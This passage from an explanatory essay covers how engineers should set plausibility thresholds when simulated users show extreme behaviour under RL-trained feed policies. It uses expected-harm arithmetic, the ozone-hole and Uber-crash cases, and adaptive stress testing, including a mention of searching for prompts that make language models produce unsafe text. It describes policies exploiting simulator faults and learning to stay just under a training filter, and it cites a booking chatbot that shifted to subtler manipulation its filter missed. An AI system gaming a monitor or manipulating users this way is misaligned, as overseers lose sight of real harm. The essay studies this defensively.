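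Tails also change when the product changes. If a new policy raised median viewing from 1 hour to 1.3 hours without changing the shape of the lognormal curve, there would be about two and a half times as many 14-hour days. A policy that affected susceptible people more than others could raise the number much further, so limits based on the old feed would no longer hold.

Finally, someone may already have removed the extremes from the logs. The Dutch Netflix study appears to have dropped eight unusually long binges, and the TikTok studies left out long gaps between videos. Such cleaning makes the next filter stricter. If engineers apply the three-standard-deviation rule to the lognormal viewing times and delete everything above the 6.5-hour cutoff, applying the rule again lowers the cutoff to 4.8 hours. A peaks-over-threshold fit to the cleaned data would also show a tail that ends near the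 old cutoff, which the engineers might mistake for a limit of human behavior. They need the raw records and a list of every deletion, and they should check the longest days one by one for signs of an idle phone or a shared account.

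## How should a plausibility threshold be set?

Whether a particular simulated 14-hour day deserves an investigation depends partly on how common such days are, which real logs can show. It also depends on how much harm a genuine exploit would do and how much effort it would take to check for one.

### Weighing harm against cost

Let p be the probability that a response is genuine, L the harm that an investigation would avert if it is, and C the cost of the investigation. Engineers who investigate pay C whatever they find. Engineers who discard the response pay nothing at first, but they have a probability p of letting through harm L, which is an average loss of p × L. Investigating is the better choice when

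p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is a plausibility threshold stated as a probability instead of a number of hours. If L is twenty times C, the threshold is 5 percent. After the engineers took the 16-hour day on Instagram into account, the 14-hour user had a 21 percent chance of being genuine. That is above the threshold, so they should investigate even though the response is probably an artifact.

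American courts make much the same comparison when they decide whether someone was negligent. The test comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals case about a barge that drifted off and sank while its attendant was ashore. According to Casebriefs, a study site for law students, liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size (L). An investigation is a weaker precaution than an attendant on a barge because it prevents harm only if the engineers then fix what they find, so L should count only the harm they would prevent.

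L is the product of three quantities: the number of users, the share of them who are susceptible, and the preventable harm per susceptible person. The share comes from the tail estimates described above. Harm per person is the hardest to estimate, and putting it in dollars is crude, but it has to be in the same units as C. With invented figures and an investigation that costs $100,000, the threshold varies enormously:

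| Case | Users | Share susceptible | Harm per person | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large feed, weeks of lost sleep | 10 million | 0.1% | $200 | $2 million | 5% |
| Large feed, one wasted evening | 10 million | 0.1% | $5 | $50,000 | None |
| Medium feed, weeks of lost sleep | 2 million | 0.1% | $200 | $400,000 | 25% |
| Small pilot, weeks of lost sleep | 50,000 | 0.1% | $200 | $10,000 | None |
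| Small pilot, severe delusion | 50,000 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $5 million | 2% |

"None" means that investigating would cost more than it could save, even if the response were certainly genuine. At 21 percent, the engineers would investigate only in the first and last cases. They should investigate even when the deployment is small if the harm is severe enough.

When the engineers are unsure of the susceptible share, they should use its probability-weighted average rather than its most likely value. If there is a 90 percent chance that the share is 0.01 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 percent, the average is about 0.11 percent, or eleven times the most likely value.

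The medium feed shows why engineers should run cheap tests before deciding. At 21 percent, the response falls just short of the 25 percent threshold. Suppose they can try the exploit in an independent simulator for $5,000, with the same reliability as in the earlier example. The exploit has about a 30 percent chance of working there. If it works, p rises to 48 percent, which justifies the full investigation. If it fails, p drops to 9 percent and they stop. On average, testing first is worth about $23,000 more than discarding the response at once.

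Some philosophers dispute whether the consequences of a mistake should affect what a scientist accepts. *Inductive Risk* quotes the argument that the strength of evidence required depends on how much a mistake would matter ethically, and notes that several authors have forcefully criticized it. The decision rule avoids most of this dispute because the engineers estimate p from the evidence alone. They consider the harm only when deciding how to act, and they can decide to investigate a response without believing in it.

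### What a strict filter saves

Engineers have good reasons to want a strict filter. Suppose a training run produces 200 extreme responses and investigating each one costs $100,000, for a total of $20 million. If 5 percent are genuine, the team spends $2 million per exploit found, which just breaks even on the large feed. If only 1 percent are genuine, it spends $10 million per exploit to avert $2 million of harm. The investigations also take time that the team could spend on problems users have already reported.

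False alarms can also hurt ordinary users. A two-hour daily limit might stop the 14-hour exploit, but if it takes away $1 worth of enjoyment from each of 10 million people, the $10 million loss is five times the harm it prevents. The limit would not be worth imposing even if the exploit were certainly real. A reminder to take a break after six hours affects far fewer people. If it would prevent half of the $2 million harm at a cost of $100,000, it is worth adding once the probability that the exploit is genuine passes 10 percent. The probability that justifies a change to the product can therefore differ from the one that justifies an investigation, and it depends on which change the engineers are considering.

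A third problem, which develops slowly, is that product managers may ignore a tenth warning after the previous nine turned out to be bugs. An investigation prevents no harm if nobody acts on its findings, so engineers whose simulator has many known faults may do better to fix those faults before investigating individual responses.

These arguments support counting every cost in C, and sometimes setting a high threshold, but they don't justify treating the most extreme responses as the least worth investigating.

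### Why a cut-off in hours works badly

A rule such as "discard anything above ten hours a day" is easy to apply, but hours measure neither p nor L. A more extreme response is usually less likely to be genuine and more harmful if it is. In this invented example, 10,000 people are susceptible and an investigation again costs $100,000:

| Simulated viewing per day | p | Harm per person | p × L | Investigate? |
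|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | $10 | $50,000 | No |
| 8 hours | 35% | $80 | $280,000 | Yes |
| 14 hours | 21% | $200 | $420,000 | Yes |
| 20 hours | 2% | $400 | $80,000 | No |

A ten-hour cut-off would discard the response with the highest expected harm and keep the four-hour response, which isn't worth the money to investigate. No single cut-off in hours would make the right decisions here, because the responses worth investigating are in the middle of the range.

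Some dangerous responses aren't extreme on any scale the simulator records. For example, a simulated patient might stop taking medication after one message from a chatbot, and the conversation would be very short and look ordinary.

### Impossible or unprecedented?

A few limits do justify rejection. If a simulated user watches for 26 hours in a day, p is zero for the response as recorded. This limit should apply to people rather than accounts, since a real account can log 26 hours in a day if two people use it at once. An impossible figure may also exaggerate a real effect, so the engineers should correct the fault and run the policy again before dismissing the effect.

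Rarity, by contrast, lowers L but not p. People can easily mistake a limit taken from past data for a physical one, as happened with satellite measurements of ozone over Antarctica.

In the popular version of that story, NASA's software deleted the low readings as errors, and the agency learned of the ozone hole only when British scientists reported it in May 1985. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace the story and published a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software kept all the data and flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, the usual measure of the ozone overhead, because nobody had reliably reported a value that low before 1983.

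In mid-1984, while processing the readings from October 1983, the team noticed a sudden increase in flags. It checked the flagged readings against a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units. The satellite seemed to be wrong, but the station's staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that new data from the station confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984. The team submitted a summary to a conference that December, five months before the British paper came out.

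Both accounts come from people defending their own team. Joseph Farman, who led the British group, was much more critical. In an oral history that a reader quotes in the comments on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Farman says that the software was flagging about 70 percent of the October data and nobody was looking. But he also says that NASA had kept the data and knew about the low values before his paper appeared. Both sides therefore agree that NASA did not delete the data, but they disagree about how soon anyone paid attention to the flags.

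The threshold reflected the limits of the method. Bhartia and McPeters explain that the software interpreted the satellite's signal using standard ozone profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and couldn't reliably process anything far outside that range. A filter fitted to an old feed's logs has the same weakness, because people may behave more extremely than the logs show. The failed check at the South Pole also shows the risk of dropping a response after one contrary result, since a second simulator can err toward what everyone expects.

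### The pedestrian the test car did not expect

Designers can exclude a behavior by leaving it out of their model of people, even if they never write a filter. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quoted an early finding from the federal investigation that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

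The final report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the fault more exactly. The car's software predicted an object's path partly from a goal assigned to that type of object, such as following a lane for a vehicle. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movements, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

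In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times. Each time the classification changed, the software did not use her earlier positions, so it often treated her as standing still. It recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The car then held back emergency braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that weren't there and might have braked or swerved violently to avoid them. During that second, the car could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The NTSB accepted that such a delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development. But Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking, and the operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named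 the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

So the missing goal alone did not cause the death, and the case doesn't prove that every excluded behavior will end in disaster. But Uber knew that crossing a road away from a crosswalk isn't rare. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people doing this, and their training covered it. The software's model of pedestrians still didn't account for it. A company is in a similar position if its support staff hear from users who can't stop watching but its simulator includes no users like them.

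After the crash, Uber allowed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of jaywalking, made it remember an object's path when the object's classification changed, and gradually removed the one-second delay. A company that keeps a strict filter on its simulated users needs another way to catch what the filter misses, such as monitoring real viewing times after release, and it has to check that someone is reviewing the results.

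### Ranking failures by likelihood

Engineers who test aircraft and cars also face far-fetched failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out that a simulation can almost always reach a failure, for example by having an oncoming car swerve into your lane at the last moment. Their method searches for the most likely failure instead of excluding unlikely ones. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions.

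The method trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as the wind or another pilot's maneuvers, and its reward has three parts:

1. At each step it receives the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose, so an unlikely event costs it more.
2. If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus, which may be zero.
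3. If the run ends without a failure, it pays a penalty that grows with the distance by which it missed one.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary maximizes the probability of the whole sequence. If the penalty is large enough, it looks first for a failure and then for a more likely way to reach it.

For the video feed, engineers could compare different routes to a 14-hour day. Suppose a viewer's daily viewing time in real logs rises by 30 percent on one day in five. If the days are independent, ten such rises in a row have a probability of about 1 in 10 million. A route with eight ordinary days, each with a probability of 60 percent, and two sudden jumps, each with a probability of 2 percent, has a probability of about 1 in 150,000. The engineers would examine the second route first but keep both.

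Lee and colleagues assume that the random events at different steps are independent, which is more realistic for sensor noise than for human habits. Someone whose viewing has risen for five days may be much more likely than average to watch more on the sixth, in which case the calculation would underestimate the probability of a steady rise. To correct for this, the engineers would have to estimate each day's probability from the days before it.

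The ranking also depends on the model of human behavior used to produce it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated car against pedestrians at a crosswalk. They assumed that a pedestrian keeps a steady course on average and that departures from it follow a bell curve, though they acknowledge that real behavior could depend on factors such as the pedestrian's attention. A model like this would rank a person who suddenly turns back as very unlikely, however often people do it. Similarly, a bell curve for viewing times would put the 14-hour day at the bottom of the ranking.

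Selecting failures by likelihood alone can also favor trivial failures over severe ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) therefore uses a reward based on a failure's severity and likelihood, which is closer to the decision rule. *ASTPrompter* (2024) applies the approach to language models by searching for natural-sounding prompts that lead to unsafe text.

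Lee and colleagues' likelihood measures how often a failure would occur if the simulator were correct, so it helps to estimate how many people are at risk. It is not the same as p, and it provides no evidence about whether the simulator is correct. A variant of their method helps a little with this by running an old and a new system side by side and looking for failures that occur only in the new one. If a simulated viewer never tires, both the old and new feeds may keep that viewer watching for 14 hours, and the comparison would remove the case. It wouldn't remove a failure caused by a simulator fault that only the new policy has learned to exploit.

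### Different thresholds for different purposes

L varies with the type of harm and between groups of users, so one threshold for a whole product makes little sense. Suppose the large feed has 500,000 teenage users and 9.5 million adult users. Of the teenagers, 1 percent are susceptible, with a harm of $800 each, and of the adults, 0.05 percent are susceptible, with a harm of $200 each. If an investigation costs $100,000, the threshold is 2.5 percent for the teenagers and about 10.5 percent for the adults. The engineers should investigate a response with a 6 percent chance of being genuine if the simulated user is a teenager, but not if the user is an adult.

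The value of p can also differ between groups. Reporting three hours of sleep a night for a week is suspicious from a typical simulated adult but much less so from a simulated user with mania. A filter fitted to the whole population would discard both responses. However, data on small groups are scarce, so engineers who divide users too finely will end up guessing the thresholds.

The threshold should also depend on the purpose of the simulation. A forecast of average viewing can use a fairly strict filter, because a few extreme users barely change the average. But if a new policy moves one viewer in 100 from 1 hour a day to 14 and doesn't affect anyone else, discarding those viewers lowers the estimated average by nearly eight minutes a day and makes the policy seem to have no effect when it has a large one. Anyone who compares two policies should therefore report how many responses the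 filter removed under each. In a search for vulnerabilities, discarding even one viewer in 1,000 could remove the only finding.

### Three outcomes instead of two

A filter that can only keep or discard forces engineers to decide before they know enough. A better procedure has three outcomes:

1. Reject the response, but only by naming a fault in the simulator, correcting it and showing that the response disappears. "No one would do that" isn't a fault.
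2. Hold it for testing if nobody has identified such a fault. The engineers estimate p, L and C, then start with the cheapest informative test.
3. Treat it as genuine when the harm that a safeguard would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the response is genuine, exceeds the cost of the safeguard. This can happen well before anyone is certain.

In the earlier example, correcting the simulator's model of tiredness reduced the 14-hour day to six hours. The engineers can reject the 14-hour figure because they know which fault produced it. The six-hour response replaces it and stays on hold, because the exploit still worked after the correction. If the exploit also works in an independent simulator, they might add the reminder to take a break while they plan a trial.

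The engineers can hold a response without paying to investigate it. If p × L is below C, they can leave it in the record and reconsider it if the feed gains users or similar cases appear. Five held responses with an expected harm of $30,000 each would not justify five investigations at $100,000 each. But if all five seem to involve the same way of ordering videos, one investigation could cover $150,000 of expected harm.

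Engineers also need a rule for what happens to the policy while a response is held, since otherwise holding the response will have the same effect as ignoring it. They could delay the release whenever p × L exceeds C. Releasing the policy to 1 percent of users would cut L by a factor of 100, but on the large feed it would still expose about 100 susceptible people, so the company would need to watch for steep rises in viewing and be ready to step in.

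The record should list every response the filter rejects, along with the policy and simulator versions, the random seed needed to repeat the run, the named fault and the estimate of p at the time. An engineer can then reopen a case later if someone finds that the supposed fault was harmless.

Rejected responses can also be informative as a group. A former NASA contractor recalls in a letter to Physics Today that in 1978 the ozone team asked for a map of where its software had failed on readings from 1970 and 1971. Most of the failures were over the Antarctic, and the senior scientists wondered what this meant. These readings long predate the discovery of the ozone hole, and Bhartia and McPeters say that at the time it wasn't clear whether such low values were errors. Still, the map showed a pattern that nobody could have seen in a single reading. Rejections of simulated users' responses could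 similarly be counted by type of user, type of content and policy version. A jump in the rejection rate from 1 to 8 percent after a policy update, or a cluster of rejections among simulated users who live alone, would be worth investigating even if each rejection had seemed reasonable.

### Testing the filter on real people

Engineers can test a plausibility filter on records of real extreme behavior, such as long days of viewing with signs that someone was actively watching, or the 19 chat histories that Moore and colleagues gathered. They convert these records into the simulator's format, mix them with simulated responses, and run the filter on the unlabeled mixture. Every real case that the filter discards is a false dismissal.

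Suppose the filter discards 14 of 40 documented real cases. The estimated false dismissal rate is then 35 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 22 to 50 percent. If it had discarded none, the upper limit would still be about 7.5 percent by the rule of three. These ranges account only for sampling error. Documented cases have usually reached a court, a clinic or a newspaper, and the filter may do worse on people whose problems nobody recorded.

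A filter that keeps every response would pass this test, so the engineers also need to test it on known artifacts. They can create some by deliberately breaking the simulator, for example by switching off tiredness or entering minutes as hours, and then count how many of the resulting responses the filter keeps. Plotting both error rates at several thresholds shows how many extra artifacts the engineers must examine to avoid each false dismissal.

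The cases used to tune a filter can't also be used to test it, because the filter may only have learned to accept those 40 people. A language model used as the filter may also pass the test by recognizing a famous case or by detecting the typing errors that are more common in real records. Passing the test shows only that the filter accepts behavior of this kind, not that the policy could cause it.

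### When the policy can learn the filter

So far, the filter has examined responses after training. If engineers put it inside the training loop, the policy learns from its decisions. Suppose training discards every run in which a simulated user watches for more than ten hours in a day. A policy that could push a user to 14 hours now gets its highest remaining reward by keeping the user just under ten. The filter soon has nothing to discard, and the engineers may conclude that the exploit is gone. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of training, their booking chatbot likewise switched to a subtler manipulation that the filter often missed.

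Rewarding plausibility during a search can also prevent it from finding failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that an adversary rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never reach a failure. They used a different search algorithm, go-explore, which found collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve. An engineer whose search finds no exploits should check whether the reward discouraged it from trying unlikely actions.

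Limits during training can still be useful. Shi and colleagues' penalty on unusual actions helped, but it limited the policy's actions rather than the simulated customers' responses, and their goal was a policy that would sell well. A team can use such a penalty for the policy it plans to release and train a second copy without it to search for vulnerabilities. Correcting a known fault in the simulator is also safer than filtering out its effects, because the correction leaves no boundary for the policy to approach.

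If a filter must stay in the loop, its effect may be visible in the results. Suppose the threshold is ten hours and a simulation produces 30 days with eight to nine hours of viewing and 300 days with nine to ten. This is suspicious because longer viewing days should normally be rarer. To check, engineers can lower the threshold to eight hours and train again. If the cluster moves to just below eight, the policy has learned where the filter is, and it could probably have pushed those users further.
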